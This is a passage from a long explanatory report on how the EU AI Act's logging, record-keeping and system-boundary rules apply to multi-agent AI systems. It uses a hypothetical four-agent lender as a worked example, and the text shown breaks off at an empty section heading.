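# Legal logging duties and the design of multi-agent AI systems

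## How AI agents exchange information and why the law asks for records

Legal logging duties require firms to keep records of what their automated systems do. They appear in the European Union's AI Act, in supervisors' guidance to banks, and in rules for securities trading, health care and medicines. When a single program receives an input and returns an output, an inspector can learn a good deal from a timestamped record of both. Firms now also build systems out of several AI agents, programs that divide a task and pass information to one another before any result reaches a person. It is much less clear how much of those exchanges the duties cover, and whether they in effect require messages that people can read.

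### Agents and systems of agents

There is no agreed definition of an AI agent, as Singapore's technology and media regulator, IMDA, acknowledges in its guidance, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Agents can usually plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a holiday to illustrate how an agent differs from a chatbot. The chatbot writes a travel plan, while the agent checks the weather, buys the tickets and books the hotel.

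Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it. Developers add written instructions, a memory, and tools such as a database search or a payment function. The model produces a request to use a tool, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which uses it to generate the next step. IMDA's May 2026 version added logging and monitoring to its list of an agent's core components, alongside access controls and human approvals.

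A multi-agent system consists of several agents that work on one task. Dividing the work can let agents specialise, save time by working in parallel, and hold different permissions. For example, an agent that reads bank statements need not also be able to send a refusal. IMDA describes three common layouts. In a sequential layout, each agent's output becomes the next agent's input. In a supervisor layout, one agent coordinates specialists and calls on them when needed. In a swarm, agents work at the same time and pass work to each other as needed.

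OpenAI's developer guide *Orchestration and handoffs* describes two ways for a coordinating agent to delegate, which differ in which agent gives the final answer. A triage agent on a customer-service line may transfer the whole conversation to a refund agent, which then replies to the customer. Alternatively, a manager agent calls a specialist as a tool, receives a summary or a classification, and writes the reply itself. OpenAI uses "handoff" only for the first arrangement, where control passes to another agent. For record-keeping, it is more useful to define a hand-off as any transfer of a task or information from one agent to another, which covers both arrangements. The guide advises developers to start with one agent where they can, because every split creates more prompts, more traces (linked log entries that let a person follow one task through the system) and more points that need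 approval.

### A lender with four agents

A lender might run four agents in sequence. The intake agent reads the application form and supporting documents and extracts the figures. The income agent compares the stated salary with payslips and bank statements. The scoring agent estimates how likely the applicant is to repay. The decision agent applies the lender's policy to the score, approves or refuses the loan, and drafts the letter.

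Suppose an applicant states a salary of 3,000 a month, and the bank statements show 3,000 in ten months of the past year but only 1,900 in the other two. The income agent calculates an average of 2,817 and marks the income as irregular. The scoring agent lowers the score because of this mark, and the decision agent refuses the application. The lender has the application form and the refusal letter on file, but neither contains the mark that decided the case, which the income agent passed to the scoring agent.

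Loan-origination firms have recently begun to use AI agents in their work, according to *MortarBench* (2026), a test of AI on mortgage underwriting. TD, a Canadian bank, has an agent that sorts a mortgage applicant's documents, calculates income, checks the figures against selected policy requirements and writes a summary memo for a human underwriter. Banking Exchange's *TD Launches Agentic AI to Improve Real Estate Secured Lending* reports that the agent cut the time for this work from an average of 15 hours to under three minutes. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026) describes a prototype at Erste Bank that extracts rules from the bank's lending policies and checks corporate loan files for exceptions, gaps and possible violations.

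Researchers have already divided credit decisions among several agents. *MASCA* (2025) arranges its agents in two layers, one for preparing and assessing the application and one for weighing risk against reward. *Beyond Outcome Gaps* (2026) simulates underwriting with a credit analyst, a risk officer and a borrower advocate, followed by a review stage. It uses 24,000 test cases, grouped into sets of variants that share the same financial fields but differ in cues such as gender, city or a gap in income, to find out whether unequal treatment enters at approval, at scoring, through extra scrutiny or in later processing. An auditor who had only the final decisions could not tell at which stage it entered.

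### Four kinds of channel

An inter-agent channel is any route by which one agent's output reaches another. The income agent's finding could travel by four kinds.

One AI agent can send its findings to another as a plain-language message, such as "Salary confirmed in ten of twelve months; two months well below; treat as irregular." *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that the sending model generates the text word by word, and the software places it in the receiving model's prompt. In *Beyond Tokens*, Liu (2026) considers the resulting trail of messages both an audit log and a debugging aid. *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026), which concerns factories, also lists as a practical benefit that a human supervisor can read the exchange without decoding it. The trail is useful afterwards only if somebody has stored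 it.

Structured messages put the same finding into labelled fields, such as an income of 2,817, a status of "irregular" and a list of the documents consulted. The two most discussed open protocols are the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and Agent2Agent (A2A). Anthropic proposed MCP in November 2024 as a standard way for an agent to reach tools and data. Google followed in April 2025 with A2A, which lets one agent delegate work to another. Their uses overlap in practice, because a developer can place a specialist agent behind a tool interface.

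*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a builder's guide, reduces the second protocol to four objects. An agent card describes what an agent can do and how to reach it. A task is the unit of work, with an identifier, a state and a history. A message consists of parts, which can be text, structured data, a web address or raw bytes. An artifact is what the task produced. The protocol assumes the other agent is opaque, so the delegating agent never sees its tools, memory or internal plan. If the lender bought its income agent from an outside vendor, the lender would receive the result and the task's states, and the vendor would hold everything else.

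In the version of the A2A interface described in Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1*, a client can fetch a task again later, but it can only send or stream messages, not fetch or list them. Ghumare adds that an agent may answer a request that takes little work with just a message, without creating a task. No record of that exchange remains unless one of the two sides logs it.

Agents can also communicate without addressing each other, through shared files or a shared memory. The income agent writes its finding into the applicant's folder, and the scoring agent opens the folder when its turn comes. *Agent Gym* (2026) describes an orderly version in which a document-processing agent works through nine stages, from classifying the document to producing the audit log, and writes a numbered file at each stage. In other designs, agents post to a common pool and pick out what concerns their role. A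 stored file shows what somebody wrote, but not, by itself, who read it or which version they read.

Latent channels, finally, carry a model's internal numbers from one agent to another in place of text.

A channel is legible when a competent person can read and understand its content from the record. Plain language usually qualifies. The other kinds of channel need a closer look, because an A2A message may contain only raw bytes, and a field that reads "flag 7" means little to anyone without the key.

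### Why records, and which duty

Lenders in the United States must tell a refused applicant why. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires the stated reasons to describe accurately the factors the lender actually considered or scored. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes a working system of agents that checked customers' identities for a consumer-credit product and settled about four in five cases automatically on the same day. One agent retrieved documents, another reasoned over them, and an orchestrator combined the results, so no single model call contained the decision. To meet the regulation's requirement, Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu had to show which document had contributed which factor, which meant treating the messages between agents, rather than the calls to each model, as the main unit of audit evidence.

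Internal audit, not simulated attacks, revealed two of the faults they describe. In the first, an outdated policy had stayed in the store from which agents retrieved documents, so customers went through checks they no longer needed. In the second, the system had logged its agents' tool calls, but nobody could connect the entries to the customers' cases. This account covers one deployment and comes from the people who built it, but it shows that a firm can have many logs and still be unable to explain an individual decision.

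The wider concern is traceability, the ability to establish afterwards what a system did and which components contributed. In *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, a policy brief from the Quebec institute Mila, Nugteren argues that providers currently cannot reconstruct which agents took part in an interaction, and that the problem is worst when the agents come from different companies, because each company sees only its own part.

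Lawmakers have responded to such concerns with several different duties. Discussions of "logging requirements" often treat these as a single duty, but a firm can satisfy one and breach another.

One legal duty is to design a product so that it can keep logs. The leading example is Article 12 of the EU AI Act, under which high-risk systems (those in the classes with the Act's strictest duties) "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events" (European Commission, *Article 12*). The article applies from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the class of system (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*).

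The Act sets out the obligation to keep logs separately, in other articles. A lender could buy a system that logs well and then delete the entries. The system would still be capable of logging, but the lender would have no logs to show an inspector.

Design documentation describes the system in general, including what each agent is for, what data it uses and how the developer tested it. The developer can complete all of this before the first application arrives. It shows that the income agent reports irregular earnings to the scoring agent, but not that it did so for a particular applicant in March.

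The duty to preserve business communications has a different origin. Securities rules in the United States, for example, require brokers to keep communications that relate to their business, and date from a time when those were letters and telegrams. Such a rule applies only to communications, and it is hard to say whether a message from one program to another is one. A logging rule like Article 12 avoids this problem because it applies to events.

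Regulation B's rule on reasons belongs to none of these. It governs the accuracy of the notice to the applicant. Guda and colleagues infer from it that lenders need a detailed record, though the rule does not say so. This is a reasonable inference about what compliance takes in practice, since a lender that cannot reconstruct a decision can hardly vouch for its reasons.

### The question at three strengths

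People can give a weak or a strong interpretation of what the law requires of exchanges between agents, and much disagreement comes from mixing the two.

On the least demanding reading, the law does not restrict how agents communicate. Article 12 refers to events and mentions neither agents nor messages, and *Record-keeping*, an online guide to the Act, notes that the Act doesn't specify which data to record. Under this reading, the lender logs the form, the score and the refusal, and its agents may exchange whatever works best, by any route.

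A stronger answer is that the firm must record the exchanges in some form. The log would then show when the income agent passed something to the scoring agent and preserve what it passed, even if that was a block of numbers. Nugteren recommends that structured logs of agent interactions become standard practice, with enough detail to reconstruct the sequence after an incident and more detail where the risk is greater. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* goes further and argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors already fall short of Article 12, because many serious failures come from muddled roles and delegation. However, its argument concerns people working with AI and would have to be extended to agents working with agents.

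The law may require a record that people can understand as well as audit. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), from Singapore AISI, the country's AI safety institute, has a companion report on agents that lists auditability and legibility as separate principles. A lender that stored every number its agents exchanged might be able to replay a decision exactly and still be unable to say what the income agent had conveyed about the applicant. If the law does require an understandable record, the lender also needs to know who must be able to understand it, since a refused applicant, a bank examiner and an engineer with the right software would each need something different.

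## What the EU AI Act's logging articles require

The EU AI Act sets out its logging rules in four articles. Article 12 specifies what a high-risk system must be able to record. Article 13 covers what the provider must tell deployers about the logs, and Articles 19 and 26(6) require both providers and deployers to keep the logs. In July 2026, the European Parliament and the Council postponed these articles through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) but did not change their wording.

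The lender with four agents is covered by the rules because Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes assessing whether individuals are creditworthy. Loans to companies are not on the list. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) points out that algorithmic trading is not on it either, so agents that trade may fall outside the logging articles. The lender is both provider and deployer because it built its system and runs it under its own name.

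### A capability to record events

Article 12(1) requires that a system be able to record events automatically "over the lifetime of the system". Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* takes "automatic" to exclude records that staff write by hand, and "lifetime" to run from deployment until the firm retires the system. Both readings fit the wording. An underwriter's notes on the refused applicant, however thorough, would not satisfy the paragraph. If the lender replaces the model behind its income agent in the third year, the system must still be able to log what that agent does.

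The Act does not define "event", and Article 12 does not require anyone to switch logging on. However, Article 26(1) requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions for use, and the provider can include an instruction to keep logging switched on.

### Which events count

Article 12(2) contains most of the substance. In the European Commission's published text, logging capabilities must enable the recording of "events relevant for" three purposes, to ensure a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system".

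One purpose of logging is to identify situations that may lead to a risk or to a substantial modification. The risks are those to health, safety and fundamental rights, including freedom from discrimination. Suppose the refused applicant's two low months were parental leave. If the income agent regularly marks such applicants as irregular, the lender may be putting women at a disadvantage, and a record of these marks would show how. Comparing approval rates for men and women could expose the disparity without that record, but it would not show which agent caused it, and a lender with few applicants might not see the disparity for a long time.

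A substantial modification is a change to a system already on the market that the provider did not plan for in the initial conformity assessment, the check of a system against the Act's requirements. The change must also affect the system's compliance or alter its intended purpose. To notice such a change, the lender needs log entries that show when any of its four agents received a new model, new instructions or a new tool.

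The next purpose, post-market monitoring, is the provider's duty under Article 72 to collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use. The online guide *Record-keeping* connects this duty with detecting drift, a change over time in a system's inputs or behaviour. If the income agent marked 8% of applicants as irregular in spring and 20% in autumn, the lender would want to find out why. A daily count would reveal the change, so this purpose alone does not require a log entry for every applicant. Article 72(2) also requires the monitoring to analyse, where relevant, "the interaction with other AI systems". This is the closest any provision on logging or monitoring comes to mentioning exchanges between agents. Whether it covers the messages between the lender's four agents depends on whether those agents are one AI system or several.

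The remaining purpose is monitoring by the deployer under Article 26(5). Deployers must monitor the system's operation, inform the provider of risks and stop using the system if they have reason to think it presents a risk. A bank that follows the governance rules in EU financial law counts as having met the monitoring duty, but its system must still be able to record the events needed for such monitoring.

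### "Relevant" and "appropriate"

"Relevant" covers more than "necessary" would. An event can be relevant to spotting discrimination even if the lender could have spotted it some other way. But "relevant" covers much less than "all events", and nothing in the paragraph suggests that a firm must store everything its agents exchange. One workable test is whether someone carrying out one of the three tasks would be noticeably worse off without the entry. The lender makes that judgement first, when it designs the log, but a supervisor can disagree later because the duty is not limited to events "that the provider considers relevant".

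The phrase "appropriate to the intended purpose" makes the required level of traceability a matter of degree. The Act's definition of intended purpose, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes what the provider says in its instructions, technical documentation and sales material, so providers influence the standard that applies to them. A vendor that sells a tool for sorting mortgage documents can defend a less detailed log more easily than one that advertises that every refusal can be traced to a document. If a system refuses loans to individuals, it is hard to call its log appropriate when the log cannot be used to trace where a refusal came from.

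The paragraph's reference to the functioning of the *system* also matters. If four agents each kept a complete log but the entries shared no identifier, nobody could follow one application through them. The customer-checking system that Guda and colleagues described had this fault in its logs of tool calls. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) treats it as a general difficulty with agents, because the decision is spread over several of them and no single log contains all of it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) likewise argues that firms have to correlate the logs of separate components, whose clocks may differ, into one trace. Neither work claims that Article 12 mentions shared identifiers, but the requirement follows from the paragraph's aim of making the system traceable.

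The Spanish AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), has published a non-binding guide to records that shows how an authority expects firms to proceed. The provider decides whether each measure in its risk-management file needs evidence of some event, and documents the decision. Each organisation determines its own needs. The guide lists 19 kinds of content that records often have, including timestamps, the model version and its settings, inputs, outputs, alerts and links to other records. The list does not mention messages between components, but its item on outputs includes "any additional information generated by the system", which could cover them.

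### What the silence about fields means

Article 12(3) is the only part of the article that lists fields, and it applies only to remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that matches faces in a crowd against a database. Those systems must be able to record at least:

- the start and end of each use
- the reference database
- the input data that led to a match
- the people who verified the result

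Secondary sources sometimes wrongly extend this list to every high-risk system. For example, a draft compliance page by the company Bauer Group, also titled *Record-Keeping*, presents the four fields as minimum requirements for high-risk systems in general. The fields don't suit a lender's system, which has no database of faces to record.

Parliament and the Council listed log fields for only one kind of system, which suggests that they left providers of other systems free to choose their own. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) similarly observes that the Act does not specify a log of an agent's session, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* observes that it prescribes outcomes such as traceability and leaves the architecture to the provider. When Parliament and the Council amended the Act in 2026, they named "Agentic AI" in a new Annex XIV, which contains codes for the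 bodies that carry out conformity assessments, but attached no logging duty to it. This omission is weak evidence, since the purpose of the amendment was to simplify the Act.

The inference has limits. One field in the biometric list supports a special rule in Article 14(5) that two people must confirm each identification before anyone acts on it. A list tailored to that situation reveals little about what its drafters thought a lender should record. The EU's Court of Justice also interprets legislation by its context and aims as well as its wording, and it seldom decides a case on an argument from silence alone. Most importantly, Article 12(2) applies to every high-risk system, so the lender can choose its fields only if its choice does not defeat any of the three purposes.

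*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* uses those purposes to argue for much more, proposing a minimum set of entries that includes transfers of authority, a system's intended and actual roles, points of human oversight, and who owned the final decision. None of these entries appears in the text of Article 12, and a firm that served the three purposes by other means would comply. The paper fairly calls its proposal a technical interpretation of the article, and a supervisor might well find such entries useful. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) is more cautious. It accepts that a bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty, and finds a stronger basis for meaningful records in Article 14, on human oversight.

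The table applies Article 12 to the lender. "Compelled" means that the system must be able to record the entry.

| Possible entry | Position under Article 12 |
|---|---|
| Application data, score and decision | Compelled in effect, since none of the three purposes can do without them |
| An identifier that links the four agents' entries | Compelled in effect, since the whole system must be traceable |
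| A new model, instruction or tool for any agent | Compelled where the change could be a substantial modification |
| The "irregular" mark on the applicant's income | Probably compelled, as a sign of possible discrimination |
| The full message that carried the mark | Open, if another entry preserves the mark and its basis |
| An agent's intermediate reasoning | Open |
| The name of an underwriter who reviewed the refusal | Open, since the rule on naming reviewers covers only biometric systems |
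| File format, field names and language | Open |

Guidelines and standards may narrow the open entries. Article 96 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15. European standards bodies are drafting logging standards, which VDE, a German association for electrical engineering, has summarised.

### Telling deployers how to read the logs

Article 13 is about transparency towards deployers, and only one of its clauses concerns logs. That clause, as given in the European Commission's *Article 13*, requires the instructions for use to describe, "where relevant", the mechanisms that allow deployers to "properly collect, store and interpret the logs". According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, writers on agent security often confuse Articles 12 and 13.

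The word "interpret" matters here because none of the other logging clauses mentions understanding. If the lender had bought its system from a vendor and the log contained the entry "flag 7", the vendor would have to give the lender a way to find out that flag 7 means irregular income. A key in the manual would probably be enough, since the clause does not require the entry itself to be in plain language. The clause directly benefits only the deployer, not the refused applicant. It has little effect on a lender that built its own system, because the instructions would pass from one department to another.

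### Keeping the logs

Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs of their high-risk systems, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers in nearly identical wording. Both must keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months, unless EU or national law, in particular the law on personal data, provides otherwise.

Six months is only the minimum. A longer period may be appropriate for lending, because a refused applicant may take more than six months to bring a discrimination claim, and a borrower may dispute the terms of a mortgage years after the decision. AESIA advises firms to keep a record for as long as the need that justified it lasts, and to authorise and document every deletion.

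The two articles cover the logs that a system generates, which may include more than Article 12(2) requires. On a literal reading, a lender that chooses to log every message between its agents must keep all of them for at least six months, including those it didn't have to record. A firm that wants detailed logs only for a week of fault-finding might therefore decide to record less.

Both duties cover only logs under the firm's control. *AI Logging Under the EU AI Act*, from the German data-protection blog datenschutz notizen, describes this as a shared obligation, in which provider and deployer each keep the logs they hold. With several agents, a third party may hold some of the logs. If the lender had rented its income agent from an outside company, that company would hold the agent's detailed log but might be neither the provider nor the deployer of the whole lending system. Punzi, Tramacere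 and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*. They found that a firm building a recruitment system on someone else's general-purpose model may struggle to get the technical information it needs to demonstrate compliance.

Article 25(4) offers a partial remedy. The provider and the supplier of a component must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. The lender could use that agreement to secure copies of the income agent's logs. The 2026 amendment strengthened the lender's position by making breaches of Article 25(4) punishable by a fine. Suppliers of free and open-source components, other than general-purpose models, are exempt from the agreement.

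Financial institutions subject to governance requirements under EU financial services law must keep the logs as part of the documentation they already maintain under that law. This rule appears in Article 19(2), reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, and in the matching sentence of Article 26(6). A bank therefore keeps the logs with its other regulated records, often for years. A consumer lender to which no such law applies has only the general rule and its six-month minimum. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* notes that the rule does not settle whether an agent's prompts, retrieved documents, changes to memory and reasoning are records that a firm must keep.

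None of these articles requires logs to be tamper-proof. Courts and supervisors regularly weigh ordinary business records that nobody has signed. Help Net Security's author, who is developing a tool that signs log entries cryptographically, therefore goes too far in arguing that a log has no value as evidence if someone could have altered it without trace. Still, a lender accused of editing its log would be in a better position if it could prove that it hadn't.

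### Who can demand the logs

Article 21 requires a provider to give a competent authority access to the logs under the provider's control when the authority makes a reasoned request. Authorities can also require full access to a high-risk system's documentation, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*. For a bank's lending system, the authority is normally the national financial supervisor.

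Under Article 77 as amended, an equality body that suspects the lender of discrimination asks the authority that supervises the system for information, and that authority must obtain it from the provider or deployer where necessary. The equality body is entitled to receive it "in accessible language and machine-readable format". The provision covers information and documentation that exist because of the Act. It does not name logs, but they seem to qualify.

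The amendment also gave new powers to the AI Office, the Commission's body for supervising AI. The Office can order a firm to explain its system and to retain all data and documents the Office considers necessary for assessing compliance, which could mean keeping logs well beyond six months. These powers mainly concern systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into very large online platforms. They would cover a model developer that sells its own recruitment agents, for example, but not a bank's lending system overseen by its financial supervisor.

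### Fines

Article 99 sets fines for breaching providers' obligations under Article 16, which include making the system comply with Article 12 and keeping the logs, and deployers' obligations under Article 26. It does not mention Articles 12 or 19 by number. The fine is up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*.

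Some sources give a much larger figure. *Right to History* (2026), which proposes a system for recording what agents do on personal computers, mentions €35 million or 7% of turnover in its account of the logging rules, but that tier is for the practices that Article 5 prohibits outright. Help Net Security gives the correct tier but applies the "whichever is higher" formula to firms of every size. Small and medium-sized enterprises pay at most the *lower* of the two amounts, and the amendment extended this limit to small mid-caps, the next size up. A bank with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million, and a small lender with a turnover of €20 million up to €600,000.

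These fines are maximums. Member States set the detailed rules, which may include warnings, and authorities must consider how serious the breach was, the harm to those affected and how far the firm cooperated. A lender that gave a supervisor misleading logs would face a separate fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, with the same relief for smaller firms.

### Dates, and systems already in use

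The logging articles were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, the date given in both *Right to History* and Help Net Security. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed that date to 2 December 2027. For Annex I systems, which are products such as medical devices or safety components of such products, the date is now 2 August 2028. The law firm Cooley says the Annex III date was postponed mainly because technical standards were late. Without them, firms would have had to demonstrate compliance before the benchmark for it was finished.

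Article 12 may not apply in full to every Annex I product. The amendment allows the Commission to limit Articles 9 to 15 where product law already gives equivalent protection. It also removes machinery from the Act's direct requirements. The Commission is to write corresponding rules, including ones that reflect Article 19, into the Machinery Regulation.

Article 111(2) largely exempts systems already in use on the relevant date. The Act applies to them only if their design changes significantly from that date on. If the lender starts using its four agents in March 2027 and does not change their design, neither Article 12 nor the six-month rule will bind it in December. The exemption applies to the type and model, so a vendor that sold one copy before the deadline can keep selling the same design to other banks afterwards without adding logging.

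The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the trigger as a system being "substantially modified", while the article refers to "significant changes in their designs". The difference probably matters little, because recital 177 of the original Act treats the two ideas as equivalent in substance. It is less certain how they apply to agents. Rewording one line of the income agent's instructions would hardly count, while adding a fifth agent that can overrule the decision agent very likely would. Replacing a model is a less clear case. A change that the provider planned for in the initial conformity assessment is not a substantial modification. But a system launched before the deadline may never have had that assessment, so its provider could find it hard to show that it had planned the replacement.

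A firm that wants to avoid the logging articles thus has a reason to launch its system early and then change it as little as possible. That is difficult with agents, whose developers often revise models, tools and instructions. The firm would also need to record its changes so that it could show none was significant. The exemption is temporary for systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030.

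## Which agents count as one system

Article 12 applies to a high-risk system as a whole, so a lender has to know where its system ends before it can decide what to log. If the income agent and the scoring agent belong to the same system, the "irregular" mark that the income agent passes to the scoring agent is part of that system's functioning, which the lender must be able to trace. If the income agent is outside the system, the mark is an input. The lender's log should then show what arrived and when, but Article 12 does not require the lender to record how another firm's agent reached its finding.

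The boundary also affects how the lender must treat changes. Replacing an agent's model may be a substantial modification if the agent is inside the system, but if the agent is outside, the replacement alters only the inputs the lender receives, and the lender may never hear of it.

### How the Commission draws the boundary

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs. Each of the lender's four agents fits this definition, and so do the four together, which means the definition alone does not determine whether they count as one system or several.

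The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, treat a combination of AI systems as "a single AI system for the purpose of high-risk classification" if the systems form part of a more complex one and their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual (paragraph 75, in the part on Annex III). The same applies to agentic systems that coordinate through linked actions, if those actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose. The aim is to stop providers from avoiding the rules by splitting a system into parts.

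This matters most for agents with modest tasks. Under Article 6(3), a provider can normally exempt a system with a listed use from the high-risk class if the system performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. A recital gives the example of turning unstructured data into structured data, which is what the intake agent does with application forms. Under paragraphs 75 and 90 of the draft, the intake agent loses that exemption because its figures feed into the score. The income agent probably wouldn't qualify for the exemption anyway, because Article 6(3) never exempts a system that profiles people, and profiling includes evaluating someone's economic situation.

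Paragraph 76 keeps the exemption for procedural or preparatory functions that are genuinely separable from the high-risk system and do not contribute to outputs that materially influence an individual case. An agent that books branch appointments would qualify. The European Commission also gives examples of tools that fall outside the creditworthiness category if they take no part in the assessment, such as one that explains the application form or one that handles complaints after a refusal.

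The paragraphs are not fully consistent. Paragraph 90 removes the exemption from a system that belongs to an influential combination "or" is part of complex interconnected systems, such as agentic ones. Read literally, the second condition would remove the exemption from the appointment agent merely because it is connected to the others. Paragraph 90 also refers back to paragraph 72, which deals with natural persons, not agents, so the reference is probably a mistake for paragraph 75. Read with paragraphs 75 and 76, paragraph 90 most likely covers only agents that contribute to the high-risk purpose.

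A lender cannot turn one system into two by placing a human underwriter between two agents. In the Commission's view, human involvement does not change a system's purpose, and matters only as evidence that the system's task is minor. For example, the chapter on public benefits exempts a tool that summarises medical reports for a case handler, who must review the relevant information before deciding. In the lender's chain, the scoring agent reads the income agent's summary and no person checks it, so the lender could not rely on that example.

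The draft is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* (2026), a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, the consultation closed on 23 July and the Commission has said it will adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year. The Commission does not appear to have adopted them as of early December, so the wording of paragraph 75 could still change.

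### From classification to logs

The guidelines do not directly cover logs, only whether a system is high-risk, and the European Commission plans other guidelines on the requirements that follow. But agents that count as one system for classification probably also count as one for logging, because Article 12 applies to "high-risk AI systems". It would be odd for a supervisor to treat four agents as one system when classifying them but as four when reading their logs. A lawyer quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons also says that classification affects which obligations apply, and to whom, along the value chain.

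A provider could object that the law often treats several things as one for one purpose but not for others, and paragraph 75 can fairly be read that way. But the provider would then have to explain which of its agents is the high-risk system, and why a log that covers only that agent makes a refusal traceable.

The logging duty may also cover only part of a system. Where a credit score serves several purposes, the Commission would assess compliance only for the high-risk one. If the income agent also helps the marketing team choose who receives offers, the lender could argue on the same basis that messages about those offers need not meet Article 12's standard.

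In practice, providers first define the system's boundary in the technical documentation they must prepare before launch. Annex IV requires this documentation to describe how the system interacts with outside hardware and software, including other AI systems. It separately requires a description of the architecture that explains how the software components feed into each other. Every kind of hand-off the lender designs should therefore appear under one of these two requirements. A supervisor can then compare the documentation with the log. A lender that had listed the income agent as a component would struggle to argue later that the agent's messages were outside inputs.

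### All four agents from one provider

If a software company sells the four agents as one product, it is the provider and must build the product so that it can log an application's path through all four agents, including the hand-offs relevant to Article 12's three purposes. If the agents run on the company's servers, the company keeps the logs stored there, and the lender, as deployer, keeps the logs that it controls.

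The company would gain little by selling four products with four manuals if it had configured them to assess loan applicants together. It also could not rely on terms of service that exclude lending, because the European Commission considers such an exclusion insufficient when the provider's examples or product positioning promote the excluded use.

The case is easiest when one company can see every exchange between the agents. Nugteren largely sets this case aside for that reason and focuses on agents that interact across companies.

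### Income verification from another firm

Now suppose the lender builds three agents and buys income verification from a supplier. The lender combines the parts and puts the result into service under its own name, so it is the provider of the whole system. That system should be able to record the request to the supplier's agent, the result returned, an identifier linking both to the application, and any version change the lender learns of. It cannot by itself record which payslips the supplier's agent compared, or why that agent classified two low months as irregular.

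The supplier has its own logging duty if it markets the agent as a way to assess people's ability to repay, because the agent is then a high-risk system in its own right. The supplier must equip the agent with logging and keep any logs that are under the supplier's control. The Commission gives the similar example of a credit agency that supplies scores to other firms. The agency's system is high-risk even though someone else decides on the loan.

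A supplier that sells forgery detection, by contrast, has no duty under Article 12 if fraud detection is the tool's main intended use, even when its output goes into a credit assessment. The Act excludes systems used to detect financial fraud from the creditworthiness category, and the European Commission counts tools that spot forged income or bank statements among the excluded systems.

If the tool rejects a genuine payslip and the decision agent refuses the loan as a result, the tool has materially influenced the decision. Paragraph 75 seems to bring the tool into the combined system, but the fraud exclusion takes it out, and the draft does not reconcile the two. The lender should log the result of the check whether or not the tool counts as part of the system, since nobody could trace the refusal without it.

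The supplier might also sell a general document reader that it never intended for lending. Under Article 25(1), a lender that changes the system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's obligations. The supplier must then cooperate and provide the necessary information, unless it had clearly ruled out such a change.

For a component that the lender builds into its own system, the main tool is the written agreement with the supplier under Article 25(4). The article does not mention logs, so the lender has to ask for them itself. A useful agreement would settle:

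- which identifier both firms attach to each application
- how long the supplier keeps its detailed log, and how the lender can obtain a copy
- how much notice the supplier gives before it changes the model
- what happens to the log when the contract ends

A small lender may have little power to obtain these terms from a large supplier, and Article 25(5) protects the supplier's trade secrets. Nugteren describes a related "specification gap" for deployers. They must monitor the systems they buy, but the Act gives them no standard way to state before buying what logging or coordination they need. She proposes that the AI Office and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, write templates for this. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which it had planned for 2026, according to MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025).

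### A customer's agent across the table

In the last case, the applicant has her own agent. It sends her documents to the lender, states what she can afford and bargains over the interest rate with a fifth agent that the lender has added. The two agents jointly produce the final terms, so the phrase "joint outputs" in paragraph 75 could, on its own, make them one system.

The rest of the paragraph supports the opposite reading, because it concerns components that someone has configured for a high-risk use, and nobody configured these two agents to assess credit together. The applicant's agent serves her interests, much like the form-filling tools that the Commission places outside the category. Nugteren also reads paragraph 75 as excluding agents that are under separate control and do not serve a shared high-risk purpose.

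The lender therefore logs documents and statements from the applicant's agent as inputs and its own offers as outputs. Whether it must log even these is uncertain, because the Commission's creditworthiness category covers systems that assess and price in one integrated process but not systems that only set prices, even if they use a credit score. If the negotiating agent merely picks a rate from a table after the other four agents have finished, Article 12 may not cover its conversation. If it can ask for more evidence of income and send the case back for rescoring, it is part of an integrated process and its exchanges must be logged.

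These articles require nobody on the applicant's side to keep a log. A private person who uses an agent for her own affairs is not a deployer under the Act, and the agent's maker is not the provider of a high-risk system. Suppose the agent reported a salary of 3,300 when her payslips show 3,000. The lender's log would contain the wrong figure but would not show whether the applicant typed it, the agent misread a document or somebody tampered with the file, and perhaps no other log would either.

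### Monitoring and incidents across the boundary

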